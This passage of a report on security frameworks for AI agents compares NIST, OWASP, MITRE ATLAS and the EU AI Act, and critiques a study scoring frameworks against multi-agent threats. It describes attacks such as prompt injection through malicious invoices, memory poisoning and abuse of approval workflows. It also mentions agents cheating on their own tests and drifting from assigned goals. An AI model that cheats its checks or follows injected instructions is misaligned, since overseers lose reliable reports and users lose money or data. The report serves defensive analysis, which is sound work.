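| NIST SP 800-53 | Supply controls for any information system | Compulsory for US federal agencies | An information system | Detailed controls with blanks to fill in | Mainly tool use; every domain except goal integrity |
| Planned agent overlays | Adapt SP 800-53 to agents | None yet | One agent or several | No public draft | Not yet known |
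| ISO/IEC 42001 | Run an AI management system | Voluntary, with optional certification | An organisation | Management requirements and high-level objectives | No particular phase or domain |
| MITRE ATLAS | Catalogue attacks on AI | Voluntary | An attacker's technique | Individual techniques | Varies with the attack |
| Singapore's discussion paper | Explain agent security | None | An agent's design | Example weaknesses for six designs | Mainly perception, planning and tool use |

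## Where do the frameworks leave gaps?

On paper, the main frameworks together cover every phase and domain, but they leave three kinds of gap. The first is a missing requirement, where no framework tells organisations to control a problem, and a new rule is needed. The second is a missing method, where a framework demands a result, such as an agent that keeps to its goal, but nobody has worked out how to achieve or measure it. Closing this gap takes research. The third is missing evidence, where engineers know what to build but still need independent tests to show that it works.

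Published comparisons mostly look for missing requirements, because anyone can count those by reading the documents.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. The study is a response to NIST's request for information on agent security.

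They started from an 86-chapter technical description of such systems. For each component, they prompted a generative AI model to generate possible attacks and explain how each differed from the known risks of a single model. This produced about 1,700 candidate threats. A reviewer with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI checked whether the threats were technically sound, and the team revised or removed those that were not. They then organised the threats into 193 items in nine categories.

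One item, for example, covers weaknesses in approval workflows, including approval fatigue, hijacked keyboard shortcuts, and requests that an attacker submits on a Friday so that they take effect automatically after two hours, before anyone reviews them on Monday.

Each framework received a score for each item: 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for a direct, specific mitigation. The table shows the best average in each category. The CDAO toolkit comes from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.

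| Category | Items | Best framework | Its average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and provenance | 19 | OWASP | 2.16 |
| Injection | 7 | OWASP, CDAO toolkit and MITRE ATLAS | 2.14 |
| Memory poisoning | 16 | OWASP | 2.12 |
| Trust exploitation | 34 | MITRE ATLAS | 2.09 |
| Workflow architecture | 16 | MITRE ATLAS | 2.06 |
| Agent-tool coupling | 21 | OWASP | 2.00 |
| Timing and monitoring | 12 | ENISA | 1.83 |
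| Data leakage | 34 | CDAO toolkit | 1.71 |
| Non-determinism | 34 | CDAO toolkit | 1.68 |

Non-determinism had the lowest average score across all 16 frameworks, at 1.231, followed by data leakage at 1.340. An average of 1.231 means that at least 77 per cent of the scores for non-determinism were the lowest possible. A non-deterministic agent can act differently on identical inputs, so it may pass a test once and fail it the next time. According to Nguyen and colleagues, most frameworks assume that the system under threat behaves predictably.

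### What OWASP's 65.3 per cent means

OWASP's material on agents came first overall, with 65.3 per cent coverage. A reader might take this for the average score divided by the maximum of 3, but OWASP's average was 1.798, which would give 59.9 per cent. The published figure is the share of items on which OWASP scored 2 or 3. If *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the shares of items with each of those scores, then

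average = 1 + *s*₂ + 2*s*₃

For OWASP, this is 1 + 0.508 + 2 × 0.145 = 1.798, so the published numbers are consistent. They correspond to 28 items with a direct mitigation, 98 with moderate coverage and 67 with minimal guidance.

Dividing the average by 3 would be a poor measure, because a document with nothing relevant in it would get 33 per cent. On a scale where the lowest possible average is 0 and the highest is 100, OWASP gets 40 per cent. For a company choosing a framework, it is more useful to know that OWASP offers a direct mitigation for 14.5 per cent of threats. That figure covers five OWASP documents together, so a team that reads only the Top 10 should expect less.

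Nguyen and colleagues also state in their abstract that no framework covers a majority of any category. That cannot be right, because a framework that covers 65.3 per cent of all the items must cover more than half of at least one category. The average of 2.16 for identity, for example, requires OWASP to cover at least 58 per cent of those items. They may have meant the averages across all 16 frameworks, none of which reaches the level they associate with majority coverage.

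### How far to trust the scores

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the threats are plausible ideas rather than recorded attacks. Their quality varies. One describes a dashboard redesign that makes people who use screen readers tab through 40 elements to reach the error log, which is a real fault in a monitoring system but needs no attacker. Five items received the lowest score for every framework. One of them, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", is a catch-all that no framework could be expected to address. Three others concern particular planning algorithms that an accounts-payable agent would probably never use.

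The averages also weight every item equally. The data leakage category includes leaks through GPU memory and network traffic patterns alongside more ordinary ones, so its low average is not evidence that frameworks neglect leaks like EchoLeak.

The way the team generated the threats also affects the ranking. Their prompts told the model to avoid risks that NIST's publications already addressed, which makes NIST's AI RMF look weaker than it is. The framework scored 48.7 per cent coverage on the resulting list.

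Only one expert reviewed the threats in the first round, and the study reports no check on whether different people would have scored the frameworks the same way. It focuses on multi-agent systems, so it is less relevant to a company with a single agent. The 16 frameworks include four from the US Defense Department but not the AI Controls Matrix, ISO/IEC 42001 or SP 800-53 itself. The Five Eyes guidance on agents came out two months after the study.

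The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but two broader findings are credible. The first is that governance documents rarely contain direct mitigations. For example, the US Government Accountability Office's accountability framework received a moderate score on 79 items and never scored higher. The second is that the frameworks are weak on non-determinism, which makes sense because most security controls date from a time when a program always did the same thing given the same input.

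A Cloud Security Alliance Labs analysis lists 24 controls missing from the AI Controls Matrix, but it deserves even less weight than the previous count because it is an unofficial draft produced with AI assistance. It may give a team ideas to check, but it does not represent the Alliance's position. The Alliance's official project for agents is the planned annex described earlier.

### How the EU AI Act reaches agents

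Legislation could make some of this voluntary guidance mandatory. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It prohibits a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems and transparency rules for some others, and leaves the rest to voluntary codes. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the timetable on 27 July 2026, because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give these dates:

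| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, or August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026, with extra time until 2 December 2026 for existing systems to mark synthetic content |
| High-risk uses, such as employment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
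| High-risk products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The requirements most relevant to an agent's security are therefore not yet in force. They include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity.

Darapaneni and colleagues examine what the Act would change by applying it to MedScan AI, an invented system that reads chest X-rays and drafts referrals. In some Indian clinics, it also books follow-up appointments and orders tests without a person's approval. They score how far the Act reaches each part of the system. Source data and the model get 3, output and feedback get 2, and retrieval, memory and action get 1. The agent, which links these parts and holds delegated credentials, gets 0.

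Darapaneni and colleagues call a system "compliant yet ungoverned" at a given layer if it satisfies every applicable rule, no rule is specific to that layer, and a harm could still start there without the rules preventing or recording it. If the Act applied to those clinics, a clinic could comply by making sure someone could stop MedScan AI, but the Act would not settle whether the system should have been allowed to order a test. They find the same gap in the other regimes they examine, including those of India, the United States and China, all of which cover the data and the model but not the agent.

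The score of 0 means that the Act has no rules about delegation or an agent's authority to act. The Act still covers agents as AI systems, so a high-risk agent will need logs, human oversight and protection against attack like any other high-risk system.

The Act's risk categories may matter more in practice. They depend mainly on what a system is for, and much less on what it can do. An agent that screens job applicants falls under employment, one of the listed high-risk uses, so its provider will have to meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027. The accounts-payable agent can move money, but paying suppliers is not a listed use, so those requirements probably wouldn't apply to it. The provider of its underlying model may have separate duties, which for the most powerful models include adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The company using the agent would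 still have to decide for itself how to protect its payments.

### Naming a risk and testing for it

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) also find in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that the major regulations predate agents. Their main complaint is about AI risk taxonomies in general. At least 74 exist, and almost all list risks without showing how an auditor could test for them.

They demonstrate the missing steps using the leakage of personal data, a risk they link to seven external frameworks. They take published results from tests in which GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, had email addresses in its prompt. The model revealed the addresses in 0 per cent of trials when asked directly. After seeing one example of a model disclosing such data, it revealed them in 51 per cent of trials, and after three examples in 84 per cent. They convert each rate into a severity score from 0 to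 5 and grade the model by its worst score. That score was 5, so the model received an E, the lowest grade.

The three rates average 45 per cent, which would hide both the model's good behaviour under a simple request and its sharp decline under slight pressure. Grading by the worst result makes sense for security because an attacker will choose the approach that works. But an auditor who runs more tests will then tend to give lower grades, so two audits are comparable only if they use the same tests.

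The example tests an old model rather than an agent, and Eticas, the auditing firm behind the taxonomy, keeps most of its other test methods and thresholds private, so an organisation that wants to run the audits itself would have to write its own. The approach could still help the company with the accounts-payable agent. It could replace a requirement to "resist prompt injection" with a measured rate, the share of runs in which a malicious invoice changes the destination of a payment. The company could measure this first with a plain instruction, then with hidden text, and finally with an attacker who adapts to the defences, and judge the agent by the worst rate.

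### Six gaps by phase and domain

The table below sorts six gaps in the published frameworks by kind. The classification is a judgement, and some gaps could fit more than one kind.

| Gap | Phase | Domain | What exists | What is lacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools acquired during a run | Tool use | Execution control | Rules for approving and signing known tools | A requirement to reassess the agent when its tools change |
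| Self-evaluation | Self-evaluation | Goal integrity | External checks that have worked in tests | A clear requirement to use them |
| Changing goals | Planning | Goal integrity | Advice to compare the current goal with the approved one | A method for measuring the difference |
| Attribution | All phases | Observability | Requirements for logs and separate identities | A method for tracing causes through several agents |
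| Indirect inputs | Perception | Data protection | Requirements, labels, filters and fixed plans | Evidence that the chosen method withstands adaptive attackers |
| Delegation chains | Tool use | Agent identity | Requirements and detailed designs | Evidence from independent tests |

#### Missing requirements

OWASP's supply-chain controls include curated registries, signed manifests, pinned versions and gradual releases that compare a new version's behaviour with the old one's. They work best when someone can examine a tool before the agent uses it. The accounts-payable agent, however, might receive an invoice in Swiss francs, search a public registry and connect to a currency converter it has never used. An allow list would forbid this, which is right for an agent that makes payments. A company that wants its agents to find their own tools needs a different rule, and the frameworks offer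 little help in writing one.

A tool added during a task may be harmless on its own but dangerous in combination with the agent's other capabilities. If the agent has already read an outsider's invoice and looked up private supplier records, a converter that accepts free text gives it a way to send those records out. A good requirement would treat every new tool as an expansion of the agent's permissions. The harness would pause the task, check which capabilities the session now combines, and ask for approval.

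General security catalogues are weakest on the natural-language descriptions that agents use to choose tools. Nguyen and colleagues examined a US Defense Department guide that applies conventional security controls to AI, and found no control in it for a tool whose description misleads the agent into choosing it.

Methods for securing self-evaluation are more developed than the frameworks' requirements. Protecting the tests from the agent sharply reduced cheating in Thaman's experiments, and a comparison with the supplier register would catch a false account number. None of OWASP's ten risks deals directly with an agent that approves its own bad work, and Nguyen and colleagues have no category for it, though they do mention related threats. For example, an agent that takes a majority vote over several attempts at a problem will select a bad answer if most of the attempts share the same flaw.

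The closest existing advice is the Five Eyes recommendation to confirm critical output against more than one source. But the same attacker can write both an invoice and the email it arrived in, so the recommendation should also require at least one source to be a record that neither the agent nor an outsider can change.

#### Requirements without a method

The Five Eyes agencies recommend comparing an agent's current objective with an approved one, and OWASP recommends locking the goal. Neither explains how to measure the difference between two goals. The CDAO toolkit requires continuous monitoring for changes in behaviour and names products that do this. Such monitoring may well reveal that a system's results have worsened over several weeks, but it is less likely to detect one agent drifting from its task in a single afternoon, because one bad run hardly changes an average.

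Non-determinism makes the problem harder because an agent can reasonably take different steps on two runs of the same task. A useful measure has to separate this harmless variation from a change of purpose. Such a change can also spread between agents. Nguyen and colleagues describe an agent that begins to prioritize speed over correctness and records its reasoning in a shared store, where other agents retrieve it and adopt it as good practice.

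Attribution is partly solved. In one example, 20 agents share a database password, so the log cannot show which of them looked up the salary data. Giving each agent its own identity fixes that. Establishing why an agent did something is much harder. In another example, one agent retrieves a legal document, a second summarises it but drops the source reference, and a third makes a decision based on the summary. Complete logs would show every message in order, but they wouldn't prove which sentence led to the decision.

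Investigators can rerun a single agent with and without a suspect document. With three agents there are more combinations to test, and if the agents belong to different companies, perhaps no one has the complete trace or the right to rerun all the agents.

#### Methods without evidence

Indirect injection is among the best-covered threats in Nguyen and colleagues' study. The CDAO toolkit, for example, requires developers to prevent injection and recommends specific filtering products. A framework can score highly for this even if the filter fails against a determined attacker, as most of those tested by Nasr and colleagues did. Frameworks would be more useful if they also required developers to test against adaptive attacks and publish the results. Fixed plans and information-flow labels offer stronger protection, but the evidence for them comes mainly from simulated workplaces.

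Delegation chains have a similar problem. SentinelAgent offers a detailed design for securing them, but its creator also wrote the attacks used to test it. Until someone else tests it on real chains, a company can use it as a source of ideas but not as proof that delegation is secure.

Chu's survey places 116 papers on a grid of seven agent-system layers and four timescales, which shows how uneven the research is. Three of the timescales cover attacks that take effect within one call to the model, within one session or across sessions. The fourth covers threats with no ordinary moment of attack, such as a hidden backdoor in the model's weights. Seven of the 28 cells contain no published defence, and three of those seven contain documented attacks. One of the seven covers attacks that work across sessions through an agent's outside tools and services.

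Chu also found no benchmark for attacks that work across sessions. The survey's search ended in April 2026, and MemPoison, the memory benchmark described earlier, fills at least part of the gap. The empty cells also need caution, because Chu coded the papers alone and only 18 of them were primarily about defences. Companies may also use defences they have never published, so an empty cell is better evidence that research is missing than that no defence is possible.

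### Extend the existing frameworks or write new ones?

The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, but others doubt that this is enough. Nguyen and colleagues argue that most existing frameworks assume fixed control flow, clear trust boundaries, no memory between runs and recognisable malicious inputs, and that multi-agent systems violate all four assumptions. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that access control governs only which data a system may use. They propose "action control", which would also govern, at the moment an agent acts, what it may infer, which tools it may call and what it may do.

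The disagreement is easier to judge by looking at specific gaps. Suppose two agents handle invoices through one shared account, and one of them sends £1,240 to a stranger. The payment log records only the account, so the company cannot tell which agent sent the money or which clerk it was acting for.

Existing controls deal with this well. SP 800-53 already requires services to identify themselves (IA-9), audit records to identify who or what was involved (AU-3), and access to follow least privilege (AC-6). The company failed to apply these controls to its agents. One line in an overlay would make clear that each agent needs its own identity and a record of the user it acts for. Nguyen and colleagues' results support the Five Eyes position here. The Defense Department guide earned its only top score for attacks on the infrastructure that runs the agents, where familiar controls on access,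 configuration and network boundaries apply directly.

The drifting agent described earlier satisfies every control even though it no longer does its job. It has stopped matching invoices to purchase orders and checks only the totals. Nobody has attacked it, its identity is valid, it has used only permitted tools, and its logs are complete. Its model, instructions and software are unchanged, so a check on configuration or file integrity finds nothing wrong.

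An auditor could try to stretch a general control such as system monitoring (SI-4) to cover this, but the control's text would not tell the auditor what to look for. This gap does need a new control objective. An invented version might read:

```
Objective:  the agent completes the task its user authorised
Record:     keep the original request where the agent cannot edit it
Check:      at set points, software or a person outside the agent
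            compares the completed work with the request
Fails if:   a required step is missing, or an action
            serves no part of the request
```

The critics are therefore right that agents need some new objectives, at least for goal integrity and self-evaluation, but this does not justify a separate set of frameworks. NIST could add them to its existing catalogue, alongside the rules on passwords, backups and software updates. Keeping them together matters because attackers also use ordinary weaknesses, such as the access token with excessive permissions in the Amazon Q case, which a company could miss if it followed only a standard for agents.

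Adding the objective would require the company to choose a method for comparing the agent's work with the request and to record the results. An auditor could then ask how often that method had missed a mistake. The objective would not supply a reliable method, though. Software can count how many of the invoices the agent matched to a purchase order, but for a task such as "improve our supplier relationships", the company would need human judgement or a model's opinion.
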